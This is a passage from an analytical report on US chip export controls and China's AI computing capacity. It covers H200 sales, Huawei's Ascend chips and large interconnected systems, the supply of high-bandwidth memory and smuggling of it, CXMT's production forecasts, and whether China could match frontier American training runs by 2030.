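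The scenarios with legal sales assume that China buys what the United States offers. When the Institute for Progress wrote its B30A study, Beijing had already barred companies from buying the H20 and another Nvidia chip with reduced performance. The institute expected such bans to be short-lived because Chinese factories couldn't meet demand. McGuire called China's refusal to buy "almost certainly a negotiating tactic".

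Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp within China, whose members argue that the country will fall behind in AI unless it acquires the best chips available. But the Chinese government was less eager, and in early March Nvidia paused H200 production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports only $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October 2026, after which shipments stopped. At the $27,000 a chip reportedly quoted to Chinese buyers, that is at most about 90,000 H200s. The scenarios with large sales therefore show what Chinese companies might buy if both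 governments let them. American policy limits legal imports, and Beijing can choose to keep them well below that limit.

The B30A study did not settle whether sales to China leave fewer chips for everyone else, and calculated results for both cases. In the March 2026 study, the Institute for Progress concludes that newly made H200s almost certainly displace better chips, because the wafers, memory and packaging they need were all sold out. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and Nvidia's newer B200 uses eight, so 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. American customers would then lose 1.7 times as much processing performance as China gained. This estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that memory makers can't increase supply. In *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), TechInsights also expected Chinese orders to compete directly with those of existing customers.

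The Institute for Progress found only weak evidence of displacement for H200s already in stock. Nvidia had 700,000 of them in late 2025, when few customers outside China still wanted the chip. Displacement affects the American side of the ratio, not the number of chips China receives. In the B30A model, if Nvidia sells 26% of its planned output, allowing those sales lowers the ratio from 31 to 4.0, and displacement lowers it further to 3.3.

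It is harder to tell how controls affect China's own chip industry over several years. Supporters of sales argue that American chips would take customers from Huawei and slow its progress. The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei can already sell everything it makes and that Beijing will reserve part of the market for domestic chips, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing Chinese ones. Ding worries that tight controls may help China build an independent chip industry sooner, one that later controls can't reach. Anthropic answers that Beijing began its biggest chip programmes before the controls and still can't match American production. That is a reasonable reply about the past, but it doesn't show whether the controls have since sped up China's effort.

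Growth in Chinese chip production matters more for 2030 than for the years these studies cover. The Institute for Progress model stops at the end of 2026 and McGuire's at 2027. If the Chinese chip industry grew quickly after that, the totals would change just as developers were assembling chips for the largest runs of 2030. The Institute for Progress also expects Chinese production to stay low only if the United States and its allies maintain and strengthen their controls on chipmaking tools. If those controls failed, the gap could narrow even with chip export bans still in place.

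## The case that China can still train at the frontier

Export controls can leave China with far fewer chips than the United States, but a training run needs only some of a country's chips. Some analysts therefore think Chinese runs could keep up with American ones if China gathered enough chips in one place, or if Huawei connected its weak chips into powerful systems. Others argue that controls will backfire by pushing China to build a chip industry that no longer needs American products.

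### Gathering enough chips for one run

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Barath Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. But he thinks these totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one developer to match the best American one. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, which doesn't require a country to have as many weapons as its rival.

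When Harithas wrote, the largest American runs used about 100,000 chips, at xAI's site in Memphis. He thought China already had enough chips to match them, and could possibly keep pace as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips. If each of those chips were as fast as an H100, clusters of these sizes would take the following shares of the computing power that ChinaTalk counted at the end of 2025:

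| Cluster (H100e) | Run in 90 days at 35% utilisation (FLOP) | Share of all compute available to China (2.8 million) | Share of compute inside the mainland (1.8 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 4% | 6% |
| 300,000 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 11% | 17% |
| 500,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 18% | 28% |
| 1 million | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 36% | 56% |

The argument is strong for the smaller clusters. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 190,000 H100e for 90 days, or 7% of the compute available to China. A cluster of 500,000 H100e would be much harder to assemble, but a determined government could probably do it.

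Harithas counts chips rather than computing power, though, and most of China's chips are slow. His 4.6 million include 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and it would take about 670,000 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of 100,000 H100s. He also counts 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about 910,000 from late 2024 to the end of 2025. But he leaves out smuggled chips and chips abroad, which make up half of ChinaTalk's total. These errors only partly cancel out, so the H100e shares in the table are a better guide than his chip counts.

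Chinese developers have concentrated their chips far less than this. The largest Chinese run so far, with a central estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would need only about 19,000 H100e for 90 days. Harithas expects the state to bring the chips together, and points to a Communist Party commission that has directed science policy since 2023 and a national computing network that pools capacity across the country. Scattered data centres lack the fast links that a training run needs, so the network would help less than it seems to. China might be able to train across several sites, but CSIS acknowledges that this would take technical breakthroughs.

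He also warns that China could hide a large cluster, for instance at an aluminium smelter, where its electricity use would look normal. The United States might then learn of a major advance only a year or two later. So the lack of any known giant cluster does not prove that none exists. But hidden clusters still need chips, and China's estimated total supply limits how large they could be.

Harithas himself doubts that concentration will be enough by 2030. If the trend in training compute continues, a single frontier model will need millions of chips by then, and he expects China's mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips to fall short. At 16-bit precision, the central estimate for an American run in 2030, 10²⁹ FLOP, would take thirteen times the compute China had at the end of 2025. Even the low estimate would take two and a half times that compute.

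China's supply will grow, so its position in 2030 depends on how its chip stock compares with America's. Suppose the world has 450 million H100e in 2030 and the United States still holds three-quarters of them. The American run in the central estimate would then use about 5.5% of the American stock in 8-bit arithmetic. If a Chinese developer could gather half of the chips available to China, it could match that run even if China's stock were one-ninth the size of America's.

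The American stock was about five times as large as China's at the end of 2025. Extreme concentration could in principle make up for that gap, but not for one much larger than nine to one, which several years of strict controls might well produce.

### Connecting weak chips into large systems

Huawei offers another way to narrow the gap. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split its parameters and calculations across many chips, which exchange intermediate results at every step over a network called the interconnect. In Nvidia's standard system, a 72-chip rack called the NVL72, each chip can send a total of 900 gigabytes a second to the others. Each chip can send only 100 gigabytes a second outside the rack, so programmers try to keep the heaviest exchanges inside it.

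Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 extends this fast zone to 384 Ascend 910C chips. Twelve racks hold 32 chips each, and four others hold the switches that connect them. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the system performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, almost twice as many as the NVL72. Each 910C is a third as fast as one of the NVL72's Blackwell chips, but the CloudMatrix has five times as many chips. It also has 3.6 times the NVL72's memory capacity and 2.1 times its memory bandwidth.

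However, CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times as much power as the NVL72, partly because it uses 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a similar 256-chip system in 2022 and dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Patel and colleagues think the extra power matters little in China, which since 2011 has added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid contains. They consider the supply of chips the real constraint. The 910C depended on foreign parts, and every one that the US government, TechInsights and others examined contained processor dies from TSMC. CloudMatrix is therefore better evidence of Huawei's design skill than of China's ability to make such systems in large numbers.

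Huawei plans much larger systems, which it calls SuperPoDs:

| System | Chips in the fastest network | Link speed per chip | On-paper speed (H100e) | Planned shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | 180 | Already shipping |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | 300 | Already shipping |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | 4,100 | Late 2026 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 TB/s | 16,000 | Late 2027 |

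The chip numbers and link speeds come from Epoch AI. The Atlas 960's speed is based on the assumption that its chips will be twice as fast as the 950's, as Huawei intends. One Atlas 960 could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, close to the central estimate for the largest Chinese run so far.

The large fast zone would help mixture-of-experts models most, because spreading the experts (the parts that handle different tokens) across more chips leaves each chip less to store and run. Huawei reports that 96% of the messages this creates are two bytes long. For messages this small, the number a chip can handle matters more than how much data each link can carry. Reinforcement learning should benefit too, because much of it is running the model to produce answers.

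Epoch AI doubts that a SuperPoD will work as a single fast machine. CloudMatrix lets all 384 chips communicate at full speed at once, but Huawei can't do that for thousands. The Atlas 950 instead groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024, and eight pods in the full system. Neighbouring chips have the strongest connections, while data for a distant chip crosses shared links that may be congested. The advertised terabyte a second is only the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

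Huawei hasn't published the figures that would settle the matter, such as the data rate between two halves of the system or between any two chips. Keeping heavy traffic between neighbouring chips requires good software, and Huawei's is much less mature than Nvidia's. Assembly may also be difficult, since Nvidia struggled to manufacture racks of only 72 chips. However, uneven links don't necessarily rule out frontier training. Google, one of the leading developers, connects 9,216 of its own chips in a network whose performance also depends on where the chips sit. Epoch AI regards large systems as arguably Huawei's most competitive area, but sees too little evidence from real use to assume that they overcome the weakness of its chips.

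Even if the SuperPoDs work as planned, their better interconnect only lets chips spend more of their time on arithmetic and doesn't raise their peak speed. Going from 35% utilisation to an impossible 100% would make a run only 2.9 times larger. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100e in 2026 and Huawei 880,000, a 26-fold difference. Half of Huawei's chips will be a version with slower memory, designed for the early stage of inference, so its output of chips well suited to training is closer to 500,000 H100e. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 2,400 of the Atlas 960 systems. Large systems strengthen the argument for concentration somewhat, but they don't remove the need for millions of chips.

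### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known proponent of the view that controls help China's chip industry. In a television interview in May 2026, he said export controls "left a vacuum that the Chinese companies were able to fill", according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says US Chip Restrictions Helped Chinese AI Companies*. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* reports that he also said that month that China "obviously has all the chips they need" and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence". Huang resigned in November 2026 during a controversy over his conduct and Nvidia's export compliance, and Nvidia reinstated him later that month.

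Huang repeated the argument in remarks prepared for a congressional interview on 1 December 2026. He said the restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market in which to develop products it would later sell abroad, and compared this to China's rise in 5G mobile networks. IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'* also reports that he accepted national security limits on exports and thought the United States should get the best chips first, so his position is compatible with selling China only older chips.

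Huang has an obvious commercial interest, since the controls reduce Nvidia's sales. *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (CBS News, 2026) reports his claim that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero. But people with no Nvidia sales to protect make similar arguments. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington is creating the rival it fears by pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who expect American pressure to speed the move to domestic chips.

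The controls bring Huawei customers who would otherwise buy Nvidia chips, and they may also improve its software. Epoch AI suggests that when a shortage pushes Chinese developers onto Huawei's Ascend chips, they find faults in the software, and Huawei can use what they learn to fix it and design better chips. Nvidia has long benefited from this kind of feedback. Epoch AI thinks it has barely begun at Huawei, because Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them.

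Chinese companies appear to be short of chips. Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans after the new American rules of November 2026 (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*). In congressional testimony published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, quoted Chinese scientists with similar concerns. Lin Junyang of Alibaba put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at no more than 20%, because of the shortage of compute. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap with the United States might even be widening.

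The testimony also quotes Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief scientist, who called production capacity "the main bottleneck", including the advanced equipment and software that China needs to make its own chips. This is the main weakness in Huang's argument, since the Institute for Progress noted that Huawei can already sell everything it makes. Huawei needs better tools and more memory, which other parts of the American controls restrict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes selling China either powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). If both were banned, China could still be unable to make enough chips of its own, even with plenty of demand for them.

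Huawei's recent growth is weak evidence of self-sufficiency. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, but Huawei relied heavily on TSMC dies and on foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It calculates that Huawei could still produce the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100s a year by 2028 using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory.

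It is harder to tell how much of China's investment results from the controls. Pottinger (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for "extraordinary measures" on semiconductors in October 2025 and that Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion in subsidies that December. The controls very likely made such spending more urgent. Yet Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. Mueller cites this as evidence that China wants to make its own chips, and it also suggests that China would have pursued self-sufficiency even if Nvidia had kept selling freely. The controls have probably increased China's effort while reducing, for now, what that effort can produce. Epoch AI concludes that they have made Huawei's progress slower and more expensive without stopping it.

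Huang could still be right about the longer term. In an optimistic Epoch AI calculation, Chinese memory factories reach 2 million wafer starts per month by the end of 2030, well above one estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. The top of that range is close to the 19 million that the central American run would need in 8-bit arithmetic. But Huawei's output would have to grow about fourfold in each of the two years after 2028, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about seven times that 2030 output as early as 2028. Huawei's main technique for getting around the limits of Chinese factories is stacking layers of logic, which it doesn't plan to use in Ascend chips until 2030. Many of the chips would also come too late for a run that has to finish that year, so this catch-up would affect the runs of 2031 and after much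 more than the largest run of 2030.

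## High-bandwidth memory for Chinese AI chips

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits Huawei's AI chip output more than China's capacity to make processors does. Processors sit idle while they wait for data, and ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* explains that this problem has grown because processors have improved faster than memory. HBM reduces the wait by connecting each stack of memory chips to the processor with more than a thousand wires. Ordinary circuit boards can't hold wires packed that tightly, so manufacturers place the stacks right beside the processor on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*.

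A Huawei Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and without them its logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) have to be stored unused. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the world's HBM, whose successive generations are HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. US export controls bar them from selling HBM2E or anything newer to China.

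In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis identified memory as the main limit on Huawei's chip production (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025). It calculated that China's most advanced factories could make enough logic dies for over five million 910Cs in 2026, but that Chinese memory would allow only about 300,000. It also noted that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax the HBM controls, but had not asked for lithography machines or access to TSMC. This suggests that Chinese officials also saw memory as the main limit.

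### The stockpile of foreign memory

Until now China has relied mainly on HBM that it bought before the ban took effect. The United States announced the ban on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Other suppliers and routes brought China's total to 13 million.

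Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had enough of this memory left at the start of 2026 for about 430,000 more 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 of the older 910B chips, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of chips survive packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, so making them used about 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because smuggled memory probably replaced some of the stockpile in 2025.

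These 430,000 chips are a large part of Huawei's output this year. The chip counts below are Epoch AI's, and the H100e figures follow from the speed of each chip:

| Chips that Huawei makes in 2026 | Source of memory | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
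| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Chips with Chinese-made HBM therefore provide only about a seventh of Huawei's computing power this year. Chips with foreign HBM provide over 40%, mostly using the stockpile that is about to run out. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which supports the total but not the split between memory sources.

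### From memory wafers to finished chips

To estimate what Huawei could make without foreign memory, Epoch AI starts with CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built. At the end of 2025, CXMT was starting about 265,000 wafers a month, only 5,000 of them for HBM. Epoch AI takes its forecasts of CXMT's wafer starts from *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), which projects that HBM wafer starts will reach 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

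Epoch AI treats these as rates that CXMT reaches only in December, and assumes five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT expands steadily, it starts about 106,000 wafers in that period, compared with 360,000 in a full year at 30,000 a month. Epoch AI calculates that the two timing adjustments cut Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

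Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% by 2028, as Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other chip designers compete for more. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafer starts per month, at year-end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| CXMT wafers used in chips finished that year | 106,000 | 385,000 | 726,000 |
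| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Wafers for Huawei, including XMC's | 90,000 | 310,000 | 545,000 |

The second and fourth rows assume that wafer starts rise evenly between one year-end and the next.

Wang and colleagues estimate that about 35% of CXMT's HBM3 memory dies pass inspection and that about 70% of the stacks built from them work, for a combined yield of roughly 25%. Each stack contains eight memory dies, and a crack or bad bond in any layer can ruin it. Twelve-die stacks are even harder to make. Epoch AI expects yields to improve by 2028.

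The result for 2026 is the 240,000 950DTs in the earlier table, each with 96 gigabytes of memory in four stacks. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, against nearly 100 million for Nvidia. It reports wide uncertainty, but finds that Nvidia would make more than twenty times as much as Huawei even at the extremes.

Huawei's compute grows about eightfold between 2026 and 2028, while its usable memory grows about twelvefold, because its newer chips carry more memory for each unit of arithmetic. Nvidia's newer chips carry less. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte rises from 2.7 times to 9 times, so it will still make about a hundred times as much compute as Huawei in 2028. In memory bandwidth,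 which matters more for running models than for training them, Huawei's 2028 output is a little over 3% of Nvidia's.

Chinese AI chip output will probably grow little in 2027. Scaling this year's output of chips with Chinese HBM by the number of wafers gives about 400,000 H100e for 2027, less than the 500,000 H100e of Ascend chips with HBM from any source in 2026. Chinese memory would replace most of the foreign stockpile without adding to the total. Output does increase by 2028, when a cluster containing the whole year's chips could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, about fifty times the central estimate for the largest Chinese run so far.

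### Other forecasts for 2026

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, which they calculated would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so that assumes almost no packaging losses. With a 70% packaging yield, 2 million stacks make 175,000 chips, or about 135,000 H100e. Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 950DTs amounts to 120,000 H100e, so the two forecasts are close despite the different chip counts. A 950DT is slower than a 910C and uses half as many stacks.

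A far higher forecast for 2026, 7 million stacks, would be enough for about 610,000 910Cs at the same yield. Seven million seems much too high for Chinese factories alone, given CXMT's progress this year, but it is close to China's total supply. At an 80% packaging yield, the chips in Epoch AI's estimate would use about 6 million stacks, including foreign ones. Forecasts of Chinese HBM can therefore differ widely depending on whether they include the stockpile.

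### CXMT's progress so far

CXMT was late with its first modern HBM. Mujtaba reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that it had delayed HBM3 until the second half of 2026. In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that it was still struggling to make eight-layer stacks reliably and might skip HBM3 for HBM3E. It seems to have done roughly that. Tom's Hardware reported in *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* that by the start of September CXMT had begun "risk production" of HBM3E, a trial stage before customers approve the product, and that mass production was possible in 2027.

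In late October, The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cited two people familiar with CXMT's plans, who said the company would start limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. A company would not normally start selling a product at such yields, and the sources attributed the decision to Chinese chip designers' shortage of memory.

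No Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory in 2026 therefore looks optimistic. If all of these chips slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 total would fall from 880,000 to 760,000 H100e.

But Huawei does have some 950DTs, which it began offering through its cloud service in August. It says their memory is its own design, without naming the manufacturer. Large 950DT systems for training were still being tested in early December, with volume supply due around the end of the year, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026). Some customers who ordered after the November export rules face a wait until the second half of 2027. In September Huawei also cut its planned Atlas 960 SuperPoD from 15,488 chips to 4,096.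 Experts quoted in 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026) blamed limited factory capacity and a shortage of HBM. The smaller system could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, about a quarter of what the original plan implied.

CXMT has little commercial reason to hurry HBM production. Ordinary DRAM yields over three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and sells at a better margin. Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the prospectus for CXMT's share sale, and ordinary memory made up about 99% of CXMT's revenue in 2025. The sale raised 66.6 billion yuan in July, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026), so CXMT can afford to build HBM lines. The forecast of 100,000 HBM wafers a month in 2028 assumes that the Chinese government will push CXMT to build the lines, which is reasonable given how much public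 money CXMT has received and how badly Huawei needs memory.

American policy could slow the change. HBM requires special tools, notably those that etch and fill thousands of vertical wiring channels through each memory die. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that CXMT had not yet installed enough of these tools to convert its ordinary lines, and that well-designed controls could greatly delay it. But in 2024 CXMT had stockpiled enough tools to last for years, and it could buy the etching machines from Japan. According to Epoch AI's survey of this equipment, American export controls cover Lam Research's etching tools but not Tokyo Electron's. Controls that don't also apply to Japanese companies would have a limited effect, so the tightened case depends a good deal on allied governments.

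Huawei is also designing its own HBM. At a chip conference in February 2027, it will describe memory with five layers bonded directly together and 4,096 data connections, twice as many as in the HBM4 standard. unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) reports that the manufacturer, yield and prospects for mass production are still unknown. This research design could plausibly affect output by 2030, but it is too early to base a forecast on it.

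### Smuggled memory

Smugglers have supplied some HBM despite the ban. According to Wang and colleagues, Chinese companies buy it through foreign offices or partners in third countries. Other firms ship partly assembled modules that the rules don't treat as finished AI chips, and workers in China then remove the memory and repackage it with Chinese processors. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that traders also use decoy processors and route shipments through Hong Kong. Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM.

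The size of this trade is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimated it by counting above-normal monthly revenue at two Samsung distributors that allegedly took part as smuggling, then converting that revenue to memory at $15 a gigabyte. This gave enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Epoch AI calls these estimates "highly speculative", and the method would miss memory smuggled by any other route. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis believed that this scheme had stopped after SemiAnalysis drew attention to it.

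There are signs that the trade has continued. According to unwire.hk, the Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, will still use a considerable amount of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Most of the stockpile is 16-gigabyte HBM2E stacks, which are too slow and too small for a chip with up to 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth. So the foreign memory in the 960DT has probably come mostly from illegal shipments since the ban, or from a minority of newer stacks in the stockpile. If so, Epoch AI's small figure for 2026 may be too low.

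Even enormous smuggling would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. In an Epoch AI scenario for 2028, Huawei obtains ten times as much smuggled HBM as it gets from Chinese factories. This raises its output from just under 1 million H100 equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei would then have about as much memory as Nvidia but get only a ninth as much compute from each gigabyte.

The scenario is a deliberate exaggeration. At $15 a gigabyte, the memory would cost over $40 billion, and the quantity would be roughly a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. It would also be about 40% of global HBM production that year, based on Epoch AI's assumption that Nvidia buys 44%. The $15 price is probably too low. The Standard's sources put unofficial prices at several times the normal level, and Stan reports that a Shenzhen broker quoted about $4,000. If that was for one 24-gigabyte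 stack, the price was about $170 a gigabyte.

Smaller flows of smuggled memory still matter for the largest Chinese run because Huawei's domestic supply is so small. Smuggled memory equal to that supply would double Huawei's 2028 output to about 2 million H100e. This would be a small amount for Nvidia, but it could let a Chinese developer have a cluster twice as large. Stricter enforcement against memory smugglers could therefore reduce Chinese runs almost as much as stricter enforcement against chip smugglers, at least until CXMT's production grows.

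### Chips without HBM

Huawei can also avoid the shortage by using ordinary memory. Its Ascend 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT but a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second instead of 4. Huawei says it developed the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, itself and describes it as a low-cost form of HBM. Epoch AI infers it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, partly because a picture of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. CXMT was already making LPDDR in large quantities when production of the 950PR began in early 2026.

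Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Writing the answer takes much more bandwidth, because the chip must reread the model's parameters for every new token. Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models that use a lot of reinforcement learning, which consists largely of writing answers.

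That objection is weaker for pretraining, in which a model processes existing text in bulk, much as it does in prefill. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 950PR has 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth for every 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the same ratio as Nvidia's B300, which developers use for training. A Chinese developer could therefore plausibly pretrain on 950PRs and keep its 950DTs for reinforcement learning. This would be a compromise, because Huawei intends the 950DT for training, and training on slower chips requires more communication between them. But the 500,000 H100e of Huawei chips with HBM in 2026 is probably a conservative estimate of the computing power that could contribute to a training run.

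Chips with slower memory could also raise later output. Epoch AI's figure of 1 million H100e for 2028 counts only chips with Chinese HBM. If Huawei also made 750,000 chips a year with slower memory, the number it planned for 2026, and each was twice as fast as a 950PR, they would add about 760,000 H100e. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's published plans that the company will keep using non-HBM memory. The 960PR, planned for the third quarter of 2027, has a bandwidth of only 2.4 terabytes a second, a quarter of the 960DT's, but unwire.hk lists its memory as HBM. Huawei also calls the 950PR's memory HBM, so it's unclear from the label whether the HBM shortage will affect the 960PR.

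### How much memory could arrive by 2030

Epoch AI's optimistic estimate for 2030, 12 to 18 million H100e, is much rougher than its model for 2026 to 2028. Epoch AI assumes that 30% of Chinese memory wafers will go to HBM, which continues the trend in SemiAnalysis's forecasts for CXMT, from 8.6% in 2026 to 20% in 2028. With 2 million wafer starts a month, that share is 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times the rate at the end of 2026.

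The estimate depends mostly on two assumptions, one of which is the number of wafers. Wang and colleagues and Morgan Stanley both forecast that CXMT will have about 500,000 wafer starts a month by 2028, which Wang and colleagues put at about 17% of the world's DRAM capacity. Two million a month would therefore be about two-thirds of world capacity in 2028. The lower estimate of 1.4 million would reduce Huawei's output to roughly 8 to 13 million H100e. If CXMT kept adding 80,000 monthly wafer starts a year and other Chinese memory makers contributed little, Huawei's output would be about 4 to 6 million H100e.

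Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980 in 2030, with four times the speed of the 960 but only a third more memory, at 384 gigabytes. That triples the compute Huawei gets from each gigabyte. Huawei hasn't published specifications for the 980, and if it kept the 960's ratio of speed to memory, even the optimistic wafer supply would produce only 4 to 6 million H100e. Epoch AI's assumption also requires much more logic silicon per chip, so Chinese chip factories could become the limit before memory does.

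Most of the 2030 output would also come too late for a run that must finish that year. A 90-day run must start by about 1 October, and a developer would need perhaps three months to install and test a large cluster. Only chips finished by the end of June would then be ready, and those would be made with wafers started by January. If HBM wafer starts grow at a constant rate from 110,000 a month at the end of 2028 to 600,000 two years later, about 40% of the year's chips would be finished by the end of June. In the optimistic case, that is 5 to 7 million H100e in time for the run and 7 to 11 million too late.

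Chips from earlier years would add to this. If output grew at a constant rate between the 2028 and 2030 estimates, Huawei would make roughly 4 million H100e in 2029, bringing its total with Chinese HBM to about 10 to 13 million H100e by the middle of 2030. This is fewer than the 19 million that the central American run needs in 8-bit arithmetic, and no single developer would get all of them. At the lower rates of wafer growth, the total would be several million lower.

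## Chinese lithography and chip factories after 2028

Memory supply, rather than logic dies, limits Chinese AI chip output today. Huawei has also drawn on a stock of more than 2.9 million dies obtained from TSMC in violation of the controls. Patel and colleagues expected that stock to run out by mid-2026, leaving Huawei much more dependent on Chinese factories.

Those factories will matter more as Chinese memory production grows, because the chips in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 need much more silicon per gigabyte of memory. Whether China can produce that silicon depends on its chipmaking tools, above all lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers.

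### Printing advanced chips without EUV

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which lets them print very fine patterns because of its short wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to China. SMIC relies on immersion machines, which shine 193-nanometre deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. A single exposure can print lines roughly 80 nanometres apart, but the densest layers of a 7-nanometre chip need lines about half as far apart, so SMIC splits each of these layers into two or more patterns and prints them one after another.

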